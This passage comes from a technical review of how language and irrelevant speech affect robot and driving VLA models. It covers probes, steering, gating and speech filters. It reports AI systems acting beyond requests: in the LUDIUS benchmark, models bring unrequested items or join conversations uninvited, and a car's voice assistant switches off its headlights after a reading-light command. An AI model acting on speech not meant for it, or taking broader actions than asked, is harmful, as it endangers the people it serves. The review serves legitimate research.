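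Grant and colleagues provide more direct causal evidence by intervening in the models. They recorded π0.5's internal activity during one task and inserted it while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot's movements were closer to those of the recorded task. In 50 trials on the real arm, they also moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the object's old position every time. The model had apparently learned to move to a fixed place rather than to find the object in general.

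In four of the five models, however, editing the internal values at the instruction's usual positions restored the right choice of task even without an instruction, so those positions can still determine what the robot does. If irrelevant conversation altered those values strongly enough, it could conceivably change the robot's goal, but the experiment did not test this.

### When language matters most during a task

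A VLA usually receives the same instruction at every step of a task, but it does not depend on it equally at every step. Dong and colleagues measured this dependence with the ratio

r = sensitivity of the action to the words / sensitivity of the action to the image.

Each sensitivity is the average amount the planned action would change if the tokens' values changed slightly. A high r means the words have a relatively large influence at that step. The researchers calculated r during tasks with English instructions. They then compared the models' internal values under English and translated instructions, and found that the largest differences tended to occur at steps with a high r. Within each task, these steps were similar across languages.

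They also examined 100 failed trials with translated instructions and identified the first action that made each failure irreversible.

| Action | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Moving to the target | 53% |
| Grasping the object | 18% |
| Placing it | 10% |
| Opening or closing something | 9% |
| Turning a knob or switch | 7% |
| Pushing an object | 3% |

More than half of the failures began while the arm was moving to its target, when the robot has to select an object or a place. The instruction matters less once the arm is holding the right object and only has to lift it. The figures exaggerate this contrast somewhat, because a robot that goes to the wrong object has already failed and can't fail again at a later stage, and because many tasks have no drawer to open or knob to turn.

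Another experiment supports the idea that timing matters. Dong and colleagues gave π0.5 Chinese instructions and adjusted its internal values to resemble those from English runs. Adjusting the values only at the language-sensitive steps raised average success from 56.7% to 80.3%. Adjusting them at the same number of randomly chosen steps raised it to 65.8%. Adjusting them at every step raised it to 79.6%, so almost all the benefit came from the sensitive steps.

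Irrelevant conversation may therefore be most dangerous while a robot is choosing what to reach for. A remark made while the arm is lifting a cup may have little effect if the system deletes old speech quickly. But if the remark stays in the instruction field, it will still be there when the robot chooses its next object. These experiments changed the language of the whole instruction and did not add remarks at different moments, so they can help decide when to test conversation, but they don't measure how much harm it does.

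### Adding words to an intact instruction

The evidence on added words is thin. LIBERO-Plus contains a suitable test, but its published results don't show how the models performed on it.

Fei and colleagues used a language model to rewrite LIBERO's instructions in three ways. One, called "Distraction", makes the instruction longer and more conversational and adds details irrelevant to the task. In their example, "push the plate to the front of the stove" becomes "before turning on the burner, push the plate to the front of the stove". The original instruction remains intact, but the added words mention something else the robot might do, so they are more like talk about manoeuvres in a car than talk about lunch.

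The other two categories describe objects indirectly or require more reasoning. LIBERO-Plus has 1,537 language tasks in total, and the published scores combine all three categories. Because the researchers balanced the categories, about a third of the tasks probably belong to Distraction. That makes it possible to calculate rough limits for OpenVLA-OFT:

- **Object suite:** The model succeeded in 99.0% of 390 language tasks, so it failed about four. Even if all four were among the roughly 130 Distraction tasks, its success in that category was about 97%.
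- **Goal suite:** The model succeeded in 53.2% of 410 language tasks, so it failed about 192. The failures could include all of the roughly 137 Distraction tasks or none of them, so its success in that category could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The distracting words did little harm on Object, but OpenVLA-OFT can do those tasks with no instruction. On Goal, where it needs the instruction, the results are compatible with both perfect robustness and total failure. Separate scores for the three categories would show how robust the model is.

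In another test with added words, Dong and colleagues placed an English prompt such as "think step by step in English" before the translated instructions, intending it as a remedy. OpenVLA-OFT produces its actions in a single pass and cannot write out its reasoning, so for this model the prompt was probably little more than extra text.

Averaged over the nine languages, the added prompt lowered success by about one percentage point for both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. For individual languages, the change ranged from a gain of 5.1 points to a loss of 4.6. The models made little use of the translated instructions even without the prompt, so there was little instruction-following for it to disrupt. The small average drop is therefore weak evidence that a short added sentence is nearly harmless. The researchers did not publish results for the prompt with English instructions, which would have been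 a better test of distraction.

Tests with real robots have also varied the wording of instructions. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, compared two vision-language-action models, π0 and π0.5, with ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model writes a program for the robot. Each method made ten attempts at each of eight tasks. The researchers observed that π0 and π0.5 performed inconsistently with different phrasings, while ARCHITECT coped well. They tested reworded instructions rather than irrelevant text, and they also moved the objects in each attempt, so they could not separate the effect of the wording from that of the objects' positions.

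Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of π0.5's task instruction, and the robot still carried out the forbidden task in 29 of 30 trials. With the normal instruction, it had succeeded in 26 of 30.

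## When sensor data protects the agent

When π0.5 carried out a task that its instruction had just forbidden, it took its goal from the scene rather than from the instruction. Irrelevant conversation, such as talk about soup, would probably not distract such a robot much, but the robot also ignores instructions. Sensor data is useful protection only if the agent ignores irrelevant text and still follows valid instructions.

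Tang and colleagues suggested that accurate sensor text keeps MIMO-VLA robust to chat. A claim like this can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence:

- The agent has useful sensor data. Researchers can test this by training the agent with and without a particular input and comparing how well it drives.
- The data survives inside the model. Researchers have to recover facts about the scene, such as the positions of other cars, from the values that the model uses to form its action. They have to do this while the input contains irrelevant text.
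- The data decides the action when the words point elsewhere. Researchers have to keep the scene fixed and change the words, then keep the words fixed and change the scene.

An agent may receive good sensor data, but its model may lose that information before choosing an action, or keep it and still act on the irrelevant conversation.

### What each input adds

Tang and colleagues trained versions of MIMO-VLA with different inputs. The table shows the results for versions that received four time steps at once. The driving score is again the completion rate multiplied by the reward, and each collision rate comes from 20 runs.

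| Input | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 22.38 ± 4.96 | 40% |
| Text only | 44.16 ± 7.39 | 60% |
| Images and text | 74.85 ± 10.97 | 25% |
| Images and text, with image reconstruction in training | 105.25 ± 14.03 | 30% |

Images and text together scored higher than either alone, so both inputs helped. Image reconstruction, a training exercise in which the model rebuilds the picture from its internal values, may also have helped, but the evidence is weaker. It added 30 points, about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, and the collision rate was slightly higher with it.

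Collision rates do not generally follow the scores. The text-only version scored twice as high as the image-only version but collided more often. When the models received only one time step, the text-only version again scored higher, but the image-only version collided more often, in 70% of runs compared with 40%. With 20 runs each, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

MIMO-VLA's most useful source of sensor data was therefore text. The text contained exact distances and speeds from the simulator, while the images were only 128 pixels wide, so this result doesn't show that text is better than cameras for driving. In a real car, other software would have to estimate the distances and speeds first.

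Unlike a camera image, sensor data written as text is easy to confuse with conversation. When there are no other vehicles nearby, MIMO-VLA's template produces a sentence that begins "You see no car here". A passenger might say almost the same thing about an empty car park they visited yesterday.

The comparison shows how well a model can learn to drive with each input, but not which input a trained model relies on. The full model apparently relied so heavily on its sensor text that the car stayed still when unrelated sentences replaced that text.

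### Whether the scene survives inside the model

MIMO-VLA reconstructs the image from its internal values at the image's positions in the input, but it forms the action at the end, after all the text. Good reconstruction would therefore show that the image positions retain visual detail, but not that the detail reaches the action.

Winter and colleagues measured more of this path in GridDriver. Its perception software combines six camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings, with 50 by 50 cells, each about two metres wide. GridDriver cuts the map into 324 patches and turns each into a token, so every token represents a particular place. The researchers compared this with a Q-Former, a module that condenses the whole map into 32 tokens.

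The researchers used linear probes, which are formulas that predict facts about the scene from a weighted sum of the model's internal values. One set predicted which places contained vehicles, and another predicted where the car could drive. They fitted the probes on some scenes and tested them on others. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect probe.

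| Where the probe reads | Vehicles, Q-Former | Vehicles, map patches | Drivable area, Q-Former | Drivable area, map patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map itself | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Input to the language model | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Layer 14 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Layer 28 (last) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Token that produces the plan | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

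The Q-Former lost most of the readable information about vehicles before the language model ran. With map patches, most of it was still readable halfway through the model, but little reached the single token from which GridDriver calculates its path.

A low R² does not prove that the information is gone. The probes can only find what a weighted sum can extract, and the model may have stored the information in a more complicated form. R² rose from 0.35 to 0.37 between the map and the language model's input, although cutting up a map can't add facts about where the vehicles are. The plan token also doesn't need to hold every vehicle within 50 metres. If it held only the car in front and the cyclist at the junction, the probe would score poorly but the plan could still be excellent.

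With the extra information, GridDriver's explanations mentioned the vehicle ahead in 64% of the cases where they should have, compared with 49% for the Q-Former. But the driving barely changed. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 0.50 to 0.47 metres, and the collision rate stayed at 0.15%.

Winter and colleagues did not run the probes with irrelevant text in the input, so the results don't show whether chat damages the model's information about the scene. It could in GridDriver, where the instruction comes before the map. This kind of model processes each token using earlier tokens but not later ones, so chat in the instruction field can influence every map token. In MIMO-VLA, the picture comes before the conversation within each time step, so the conversation in that step can't change the values the model computes for the picture, though it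 can still affect the action.

To find out, a researcher could run the same probes with conversation about soup and with neutral control text. If R² at the plan token fell only with the soup conversation, the conversation would have disturbed the model's information about the scene. If R² stayed the same but the path moved, the model would still have had the information, but the information would not have determined the path. Winter and colleagues' text edits suggest that the second outcome is possible, since a false statement that the road was clear lengthened the plan even when something was blocking the way.

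### When the words and the scene disagree

An agent can also rely too much on the scene and ignore the instruction. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) put a single object in front of a real robot arm and asked for a different one. If asked for ketchup when only mustard is on the table, the arm should do nothing. Three versions of π0 and π0.5 usually picked up the object anyway, in more than 75% of attempts for many pairs of objects.

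The proposed remedy, OBEYED-VLA, uses a separate vision-language model to control what the arm's model receives. It lists the objects that the instruction requires, finds them in the camera images and hides everything else. The arm's model then gets only the shapes and distances of the selected objects. If the ketchup is missing, the mustard should be hidden too, which leaves nothing to pick up. With this addition, the arm correctly did nothing in about 95% of trials, compared with at most 40% for the best ordinary model. The addition also slows the arm. Each control cycle took 0.78 seconds, of which π0 needed only 0.15. Running some steps in parallel and skipping others cut the delay over a whole task to about 13%, which is acceptable for a tabletop arm but not for a car that has to react within a tenth of a second.

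Vo and colleagues tested distracting objects, not distracting speech. If someone said "Put the ketchup in the bin, I never liked mustard", a good language model would probably select only the ketchup, but if it selected the mustard too, the mustard would stay in the filtered images. The arm's model also receives the complete sentence along with those images.

*Cartender* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much existing driving models depend on their instructions. Removing the instruction moved Qwen-Drive's plans by an average of 6 centimetres, LMDrive's by 18 centimetres and SimLingo's by 2.5 metres. Given two different feasible requests for the same scene, Qwen-Drive could follow both in 21% of pairs, LMDrive in 3% and SimLingo in 50%. *Cartender* judged plans for fixed inputs, and SimLingo did much worse in Language2Drive's closed-loop test, where the car had to complete the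 manoeuvres. The three models also used different data and interfaces, so the figures are not a ranking. But chat can do little harm to a plan that moves only 6 centimetres when the instruction is removed, though a passenger can't do much to direct the car either.

### Letting the scene limit the instruction

Cartender, the system that Chen and colleagues built, turns the influence of language up or down according to whether the scene allows what the passenger wants. It does this in five steps:

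1. A language component works out which manoeuvre the instruction most probably asks for and how confident it is, c.
2. A vision component estimates the probability p that the scene supports this manoeuvre. For a left turn on a road with no junction, p should be low.
3. The system multiplies the two to get a gate value, g = c × p, between 0 and 1.
4. The planner starts from random noise and refines it into a path. At each stage it calculates one adjustment without the instruction, v₀, and one with it, v₁, and applies v₀ + g × (v₁ − v₀). At g = 0 the words have no effect, and at g = 1 they have their full effect.
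5. The planner does this 24 times from different noise, discards paths that are physically implausible or uncomfortable, and ranks the rest. A path's score is b + g² × r. The base score b depends on the scene and the path but not on the instruction, while r, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how well the path suits the instruction.

Suppose the confidence is 0.9. If the scene supports the manoeuvre with p = 0.9, then g is 0.81 and the instruction can raise or lower a path's score by up to 0.66. If p is 0.2, g falls to 0.18 and that limit falls to 0.03, so the instruction barely affects the ranking.

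To train the vision component, the researchers needed examples of requests that are infeasible in the scene. Recorded drives do not contain any, so they constructed their own and labelled them as infeasible. Two reviewers checked 228 of these labels and confirmed 89%.

The gate separated the two kinds of request reasonably well. Its value averaged 0.77 for feasible instructions and 0.31 for infeasible ones, and a randomly chosen feasible instruction had an 86% chance of getting a higher value than a randomly chosen infeasible one. The next table shows how the gate affected the plans. The figures for infeasible requests are derived from the published rates at which the car attempted them, 53.36% and 14.18%.

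| | No gate | Same gate value for every request | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible requests followed | 61.6% | – | 43.8% |
| Infeasible requests not carried out | 46.6% | – | 85.8% |
| Average of the two | 54.1% | 61.9% | 64.8% |

The learned gate prevented most attempts at impossible manoeuvres, but the car also followed far fewer of the requests it should have followed. Reducing the influence of language by the same amount for every request achieved 7.8 of the 10.7 points of improvement (middle column), which suggests that much of the benefit did not come from comparing the words with the scene.

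The average also gives both kinds of request equal weight, and a real passenger probably asks for few impossible things. With these rates, the gate handles more requests correctly only if over 31% of them are infeasible:

17.8 / (17.8 + 39.2) ≈ 0.31,

where 17.8 is the number of percentage points lost on feasible requests and 39.2 is the number gained on infeasible ones. One could still prefer the gate at a lower share, since a missed turn is usually less serious than an attempt to turn where there is no road.

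Another of Chen and colleagues' results suggests the opposite. When they removed the gate from the full system, the share of pairs in which the car followed both feasible requests fell from 57% to 42%. They note that this measure differs from the one in the table, and it is unclear which better reflects a passenger's experience. All of these results are open-loop, and none involves unrelated speech.

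A remark about soup on its own matches no manoeuvre, so the language component's confidence should be low and the gate nearly closed. If the passenger says "Turn left, that soup needed salt", the language component has to recognise the left turn. If it does, the gate opens and the planner receives the whole sentence, including the remark about soup. If the remark lowers the component's confidence, the car gives less weight to a valid instruction. If the passenger says "We turned left here last time", the scene does support a left turn, so nothing in the camera images would make the gate close.

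Checking what people say against what the sensors show can protect the car from remarks that suggest something impossible, but it can't tell whether a remark about something the car could safely do is a request or just a comment.

### Amplifying the instruction

Residual steering uses almost the same formula as Cartender for the opposite purpose. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, wanted robots to depend less on what they habitually do in a scene and more on the instruction. Their method runs the model twice, once without an instruction and once with it, and combines the scores for each possible action:

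steered score = V + γ × (L − V).

V is the score from the images alone, L is the score with the instruction added, and γ is a number greater than 1. The difference L − V is the change the instruction made, and γ enlarges it.

Say a robot has two cups in front of it and usually takes the left one. Without an instruction, the model scores the left cup 3.0 and the right cup 1.0. When told to take the right cup, it scores the left 2.5 and the right 2.2, so the robot still takes the left. With γ = 2, the steered scores are 2.0 for the left and 3.4 for the right, and the robot takes the right cup.

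Steering also amplifies the effect of irrelevant words, because L contains the effect of all the words. Suppose a remark about soup shifts the scores with the instruction to 3.1 for the left cup and 1.9 for the right. The remark has moved the balance between the cups by 0.9 towards the left, and steering doubles this to 1.8. The steered scores become 3.2 and 2.8, so the robot goes back to the wrong cup. Alpamayo 2.0's guidance weight has the same problem.

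Zhan and colleagues added distracting phrases to instructions on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, and published the scores separately. In their example, "Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" became "Once you've got a steady hold, put the wine bottle on the cabinet top." They did not test unrelated speech, but this is closer to such a test than the LIBERO-Plus results are. As a second remedy, they trained the models on many paraphrases of each instruction. The table shows the success rates.

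| Model | Original instruction | With distracting phrase |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 95.8% | 55.8% |
| π0 with steering | 92.2% | 59.0% |
| π0 with paraphrase training | 94.8% | 83.6% |
| π0 with both | 93.4% | 85.4% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| π0.5 with steering | 96.6% | 94.6% |
| π0.5 with paraphrase training | 99.6% | 94.6% |
| π0.5 with both | 95.8% | 97.2% |

Adding a harmless phrase lowered π0's success rate by 40 percentage points. The instruction itself also changed slightly, but this probably explains little of the drop, because π0 still succeeded in 91.4% of trials when the researchers only replaced words with synonyms. The newer π0.5's success rate fell by just four points, but this result depended on which language model wrote the phrases. ChatGPT-5.2 wrote the ones in the table. With phrases by DeepSeek-R1, π0.5's success rate was 84.8%.

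Steering did little against the distracting phrases. It raised π0's success rate by 3.2 percentage points, which could be chance if each figure comes from 500 trials, as the rounding suggests. Paraphrase training raised it by almost 28 points, perhaps because a model trained on many wordings of the same task learns which words matter. But the phrases were about handling objects, and nobody knows whether the benefit would extend to conversation about an unrelated subject such as soup.

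With steering, π0's average success across all four LIBERO suites rose much more when the instruction was blank, from 25.2% to 63.4%, but the formula can't explain this gain. With no instruction, L and V are the same, so their difference is zero and γ has nothing to enlarge. Success indeed stayed between 63% and 66% as γ rose from 1.25 to 3. The improvement must have come from something else, most likely a change in training that accustomed the model to missing instructions.

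Steering had a similar effect when the whole instruction was "do something", raising π0's success rate from 26.3% to 62.5%. Zhan and colleagues expect steering to make a robot hesitate over such vague requests, which they describe as a safety benefit, but in these tests it made the robot more likely to complete a task that nobody had named. The benchmark counts this as success, but in a kitchen, a robot that behaved this way could start work just because somebody spoke.

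Too much steering made damaged instructions more harmful. When Zhan and colleagues masked 40% of the words, π0 succeeded in 61.0% of trials at γ = 1.25 and in 25.8% at γ = 3. Even with the correct instruction, its success rate fell from 92.5% to 82.0%. π0.5's success rate changed much less and fell mainly when 80% of the words were masked.

### Cars that use language only in training

A designer can prevent all of these problems by using language only in training. One example in Guo and Su's survey is Orion-Lite, a vision-only driving model with 0.1 billion parameters. Its developers trained it to imitate a language-based model with 7 billion parameters, and it outperformed that model on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test.

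Conversation cannot distract a car like this, but passengers also cannot direct it by speaking. They would have to choose a destination on a screen and could not ask the car to stop behind the blue van. This may be sensible for a shuttle on a fixed route, but it would prevent a robot from doing its job if that job is to fetch whatever its owner asks for.

Running the language model only in difficult scenes is a compromise. According to Guo and Su, DualDriveVLA, which does this, scores 91.0 on NAVSIM, a test that rates planned paths for safety and progress, while a version that runs both its systems on every frame scores 92.1. Under the selective design, passengers' words could influence the driving in far fewer situations, but those would be the difficult ones, where a mistake is more likely to matter. A request made on an easy stretch of road would get no response unless speech could also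 switch the language model on, in which case irrelevant chat could switch it on too.

The benchmarks in these comparisons measure driving and speed, but not how many valid requests a car misses when its language model is off.

### Separate channels for chat and commands

MIMO-VLA has separate outputs for conversation and driving, but separating the inputs would be a stronger measure. The car could send all speech to a chat assistant and pass only commands to the driving model.

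This can also be done with one model. Each token can draw only on what comes before it, so text written after the plan can't affect the plan. Winter and colleagues used this order for GridDriver's explanations on their research vehicle, where the model planned in real time while a person drove. GridDriver first calculates the path, which takes about 33 milliseconds including perception. It then writes its explanation, which takes about 150 milliseconds, while planning continues for later frames. Each new plan starts from the instruction and the latest map, without the previous explanation, so the explanations don't affect later plans.

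A passenger's question could go in the same place, rather than before the plan, where it went in GridDriver's question-answering test. GridDriver could still use the map to answer it, but the question would not affect where the car went. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement with real conversation.

Someone or something still has to decide which words are commands. Suppose a drive includes 10 requests and 300 other remarks, and software sorts each correctly 98% of the time. On average, it would lose one request every five drives and let through six remarks per drive. More than a third of the messages reaching the driving model would be chat, so the model would still have to handle irrelevant text. A stricter setting would let less chat through but lose more requests.

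A button that the passenger holds down while giving a command would keep out nearly all chat without the system having to sort chat from commands. But it would also block urgent warnings, such as "Watch out for that bike!", when the passenger has no time to reach for the button.

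## Speech around real cars and robots

The 98% accuracy of the speech-sorting software in the last example was chosen only for illustration. Real speech is hard to sort because people talk over each other, mutter, and turn from the robot to a friend between sentences. Recordings and tests of such conversations show how often systems mistake who is being spoken to, although most measure unwanted replies rather than unwanted movements.

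### How people talk around an agent that answers everything

In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied two sets of videos from France. One has 100 recordings from 2022 of museum visitors with Pepper, a humanoid robot. The other has 11 recordings from 2025 of people using ChatGPT's voice mode on a phone while doing something else, such as playing cards. They used conversation analysis, transcribing every pause, glance, gesture and change of volume, then working out from each response how people had understood what came just before it. They present three excerpts in detail, one of them with the robot.

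Pepper's software detects speech, waits for a silence, and treats whatever came before the silence as a finished remark that needs an answer. It does not check who the speaker was addressing. OpenAI does not disclose how ChatGPT's voice mode determines when to speak, but the researchers conclude from OpenAI's technical documentation that the voice mode also relies on silence.

In the robot excerpt, a visitor, Tom, talks to Pepper while his companion, Ana, watches. When Tom speaks to the robot, he faces it, leans in, and talks more loudly, slowly and clearly than usual. When he speaks to Ana, he looks towards her and lowers his voice so much that the room's recording equipment barely picks it up. Ana does the same. She quietly says "you are not very smart", which is phrased as if for Pepper but meant for only Tom to hear.

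This short exchange contains most of the problems that a filter would face:

- **A half-heard remark:** Tom mutters a syllable, and Pepper asks "what?"
- **Overlapping speech:** Tom has already begun his next question when Pepper says this, so they talk at the same time.
- **A transcription error:** Tom says that he has to go, but Pepper's screen shows that he *can* go.
- **A misread remark:** Tom's last goodbye is "salut", which can also mean "hi" in French. Pepper replies "hello" and starts a new conversation.
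- **Talk meant for someone else:** As Tom and Ana chat on their way out, Pepper asks "what?" again and waves.

Pepper also made the same series of arm movements twice during the goodbyes, each time ending with a raised fist. The gestures were harmless, but the robot reacted to any speech it detected.

The ChatGPT recordings show how much effort people put into avoiding this. During the card game, one player asked the assistant how many cards to deal. A friend who knew the answer held up three fingers and mouthed "three" so that the assistant wouldn't hear him. In another recording, a woman called Emma, who was using a voice assistant for the first time, wanted it to read her the newspaper. Five times she said something like "yes" or "alright" to show that she was listening, and each time the assistant broke off, often mid-word. When she whispered "yes", it carried on. After the fifth interruption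 she stopped making these remarks.

A stray "yes" could matter more in a car, where it might confirm a manoeuvre. One system described earlier asks for confirmation before a manoeuvre, but this protects against misheard commands only if the car can tell whether a "yes" was meant for it or for the person in the next seat.

The three excerpts show that people change how they talk once they know that a machine will respond to everything. They are too few to show how common this is, and Rudaz and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Recordings of experienced users may therefore contain less stray speech than a system would face with children, guests or first-time passengers. Whispering and holding up fingers are also less practical for someone driving on a motorway.

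### Can a model tell when it is being addressed?

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Duplex-MPE*, tested this with speech models that can listen while they talk. They created 2,000 scenarios in which three or four people chat near an assistant called Aria. A language model wrote the scripts and speech software voiced them. Each conversation contains one request that Aria should answer and remarks that it should ignore because the speaker is only mentioning Aria, talking to someone else or thinking aloud. Every scenario has one version in which the speaker uses Aria's name in the request and another in which the context shows who the request is for.

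The researchers tested eight speech models with downloadable weights and compared them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that received a written transcript with the speakers' names. Gemini's response rate was 64.3 percentage points higher for requests that used Aria's name than for those that did not. Both kinds were genuine requests, so Gemini must have missed at least 64.3% of the ones without the name, even with a perfect transcript. A car that used a filter like this might not respond to a passenger who says "could you slow down a bit?" without naming it.

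The eight speech models responded about equally often whether or not the speaker used the name, but this is poor evidence that they knew when someone was addressing them. Several talked often but gave wrong answers or spoke when they should have been quiet. The measure also counts speech that was already under way when the request ended, so a model that talks constantly would appear to respond to everything.

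*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has models control a simulated household robot that can speak, walk, fetch things and operate devices. The test has 750 scored episodes set in six simulated weeks of home life. Software checks the results of the robot's actions, such as who is holding the blue bowl at the end, and a language model judges what the robot said where the wording matters.

LUDIUS has no separate score for knowing when to respond, but three of its 15 skills come close:

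- **Multi-person requests:** The robot has to keep track of who asked for what. If one resident asks for a book while another asks for a mug, each must get the right item.
- **Engagement and turn signals:** The robot has to notice when a conversation is over, for example when someone says goodbye and turns away.
- **Proactive intervention:** In some episodes the robot should stay out of things. For example, two residents talk to each other and pause for three seconds, and the robot must not join in.

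Proactive intervention belongs to a group of five skills with a mean pass rate of 68.2%, averaged over the best model from each of six developers. The other two skills belong to a group of ten with a mean of 81.6%. The table shows each model's pass rate for all episodes and for the 100 that focus on situations involving several people. Those 100 mostly test secrets and competing wishes, so they only roughly indicate whether a model can identify who is being addressed.

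| Model | All episodes | Several people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.3% | 56% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.5% | 42% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with extra training | 52.9% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 35.1% | 12% |
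| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 33.7% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.8% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 13% |

With 100 episodes, a six-point gap in the last column, such as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, could easily be due to chance. The scores at the bottom are low because GPT-4o and some of the open models often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents heard nothing.

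In about 40% of the proactive intervention episodes that the stronger models failed, the robot offered help that nobody needed or joined a conversation that did not include it. For example, most of the six strongest models, which were among the best available in late 2026, brought a resident her cup while she was reading, though nobody had asked for it.

These results probably overstate the models' ability, because LUDIUS removes most of the difficulties in the Pepper recording. The robot receives each remark as complete, correct text with the speaker's name attached, and simulated time stops while the model generates its response.

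The benchmark also shows why a robot can't ignore everything that isn't a command. When a resident says "It's arctic here", the robot should turn on the heating. When another says they're still full from lunch, it should take away the food it has just offered. A filter that removed both remarks as small talk would make the robot fail.

### Filters in front of the model

The simplest filter is a wake word, a fixed phrase such as the assistant's name that must come before each command. In *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026) put the precision of wake words above 99% in controlled conditions, meaning almost every activation is intended. However, people have to interrupt their conversation to say the phrase, and they may say it when talking about the device. Two robots with the same wake word in one room may both respond. A wake word marks only the start of a command,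 so chat right after the command may also get through.

A second filter uses the speaker's position. With two or more microphones, software can estimate which direction a voice comes from and suppress sound from elsewhere, a technique called beamforming. A car could use this to accept commands only from the driver's seat. That would block chat from the back, but also a passenger's valid request, and it can't separate the driver's commands to the car from remarks to a friend.

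A device-directed speech detector is a classifier that estimates the probability that a remark is meant for the device. SAS, from the company Attention Labs, does this before transcription, so it works from sound rather than words. It first uses beamforming, then scores how the remark sounds, then adjusts the score according to the last few exchanges. If the final score is below a threshold, SAS doesn't pass the remark on.

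The sound of a remark helps identify whether it is addressed to a machine, because most people speak more loudly, slowly and deliberately to one, as Tom did with Pepper. But people may speak fast in an emergency, and a detector that relies on slow, careful speech might reject an urgent warning.

Kim, Anjum and colleagues tested SAS on 60 hours of English conversation between several speakers. They report precision, the share of accepted remarks that were meant for the device, and recall, the share of remarks meant for the device that the system accepted. F1 combines the two:

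F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphones only | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Microphones and camera | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Microphones and camera, without recent history | – | – | 0.57 |

With microphones alone, the system would miss 17 of every 100 requests and mistake about ten other remarks for requests. With a camera, it would miss seven and mistake about three. A camera can show which way a speaker is facing, which helps with someone like Tom, but a driver should be facing the road no matter who they are talking to.

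Precision also depends on how much people chat. If a family in a car made three times as many unrelated remarks per request as the people in the test, and the detector rejected the same share of them, it would accept about 31 unrelated remarks for every 83 requests. Its precision would fall from 89% to 73%.

Recent history made the biggest difference because remarks such as "do it again" can sound the same whether the speaker is addressing a person or a device. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous remarks, so history may matter less in ordinary use. The test used the company's private recordings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the figures.

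Irrelevant context can also impair a filter meant to screen out irrelevant speech. Kim, Anjum and colleagues cite work by Kong and colleagues on recognising when someone is talking to the wearer of a camera. Including the previous ten seconds improved the results, but going back more than 15 seconds made them worse because the extra material was irrelevant.

Many studies instead report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of requests missed equals the share of chat accepted. Making a detector stricter reduces the chat it accepts but makes it miss more requests. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (2025) reports the equal error rate separately for each way of activating the assistant, but also plots the errors at other settings, because a single number doesn't show this trade-off.

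Kim, Anjum and colleagues list equal error rates of 5.2% and 6.5% for two earlier detectors, which both used information from speech recognition as well as sound. On the imaginary drive with 10 requests and 300 other remarks, the 5.2% rate would mean losing one request every two drives and letting through about 16 other remarks per drive. More than 60% of what reached the driving model would be chat. These are rough estimates because the researchers did not test those detectors on conversation in cars.

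### A voice command that turned off the headlights

Cars on sale already let drivers control some safety-related functions by voice. On 25 February 2026, a man in Guangxi, China, was driving a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, on a motorway without street lights. According to 吳 in *領克語音識別錯熄全車燈光 車主喚開竟答「仲未識喔」 官方回應*, he said "Lynk, Lynk, turn off all the reading lights", and the car switched off all its lights, including the headlights. He asked the car to turn them back on, but spoke too fast for the system to recognise the request. In the dashcam video, the assistant replies that it can't do that yet. The car hit the guardrail, and nobody was hurt.

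This case is unusually well documented. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) cites both a video of the crash and an admission from the manufacturer. Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co executive, apologised the next day and announced a software update. While the car is moving, drivers can now switch off the headlights only by hand.

The published explanations are vague. Mu called the problem a voice-control error. Zhang Xiang, an industry expert quoted in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026), blamed voice recognition and the control logic in the car's cabin system. The software may have missed the word "reading", or it may have transcribed the command correctly but applied it to too many lights.

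After the crash, some other owners tried similar commands in their own cars, and their results make the second explanation more plausible. World Journal's *駕駛喊「關閱讀燈」 領克語音系統竟滅大燈…撞車了* collected these results and the companies' replies.

| Car | What owners reported | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zeekr 007 | It refused "turn off the headlights" but carried out "turn off all the car lights" | Voice can switch off the exterior lights only in park, and only with an explicit command |
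| Deepal | It told the driver to use the manual control, but switched off the lights anyway | It fixed the fault, which it described as an isolated case |
| Tesla | It told the driver to stop the car first | – |
| Xiaomi | It told the driver to shift into park first | – |

The Zeekr's owner tested it while it was stationary but in drive. Its safety check apparently detected only commands that named the headlights and missed others that would switch them off. Zeekr confirmed that a few vague commands could switch off the headlights. The Z20 driver's command also contained the word "all", so a similar mistake may have caused the crash, although Lynk & Co has not confirmed this.

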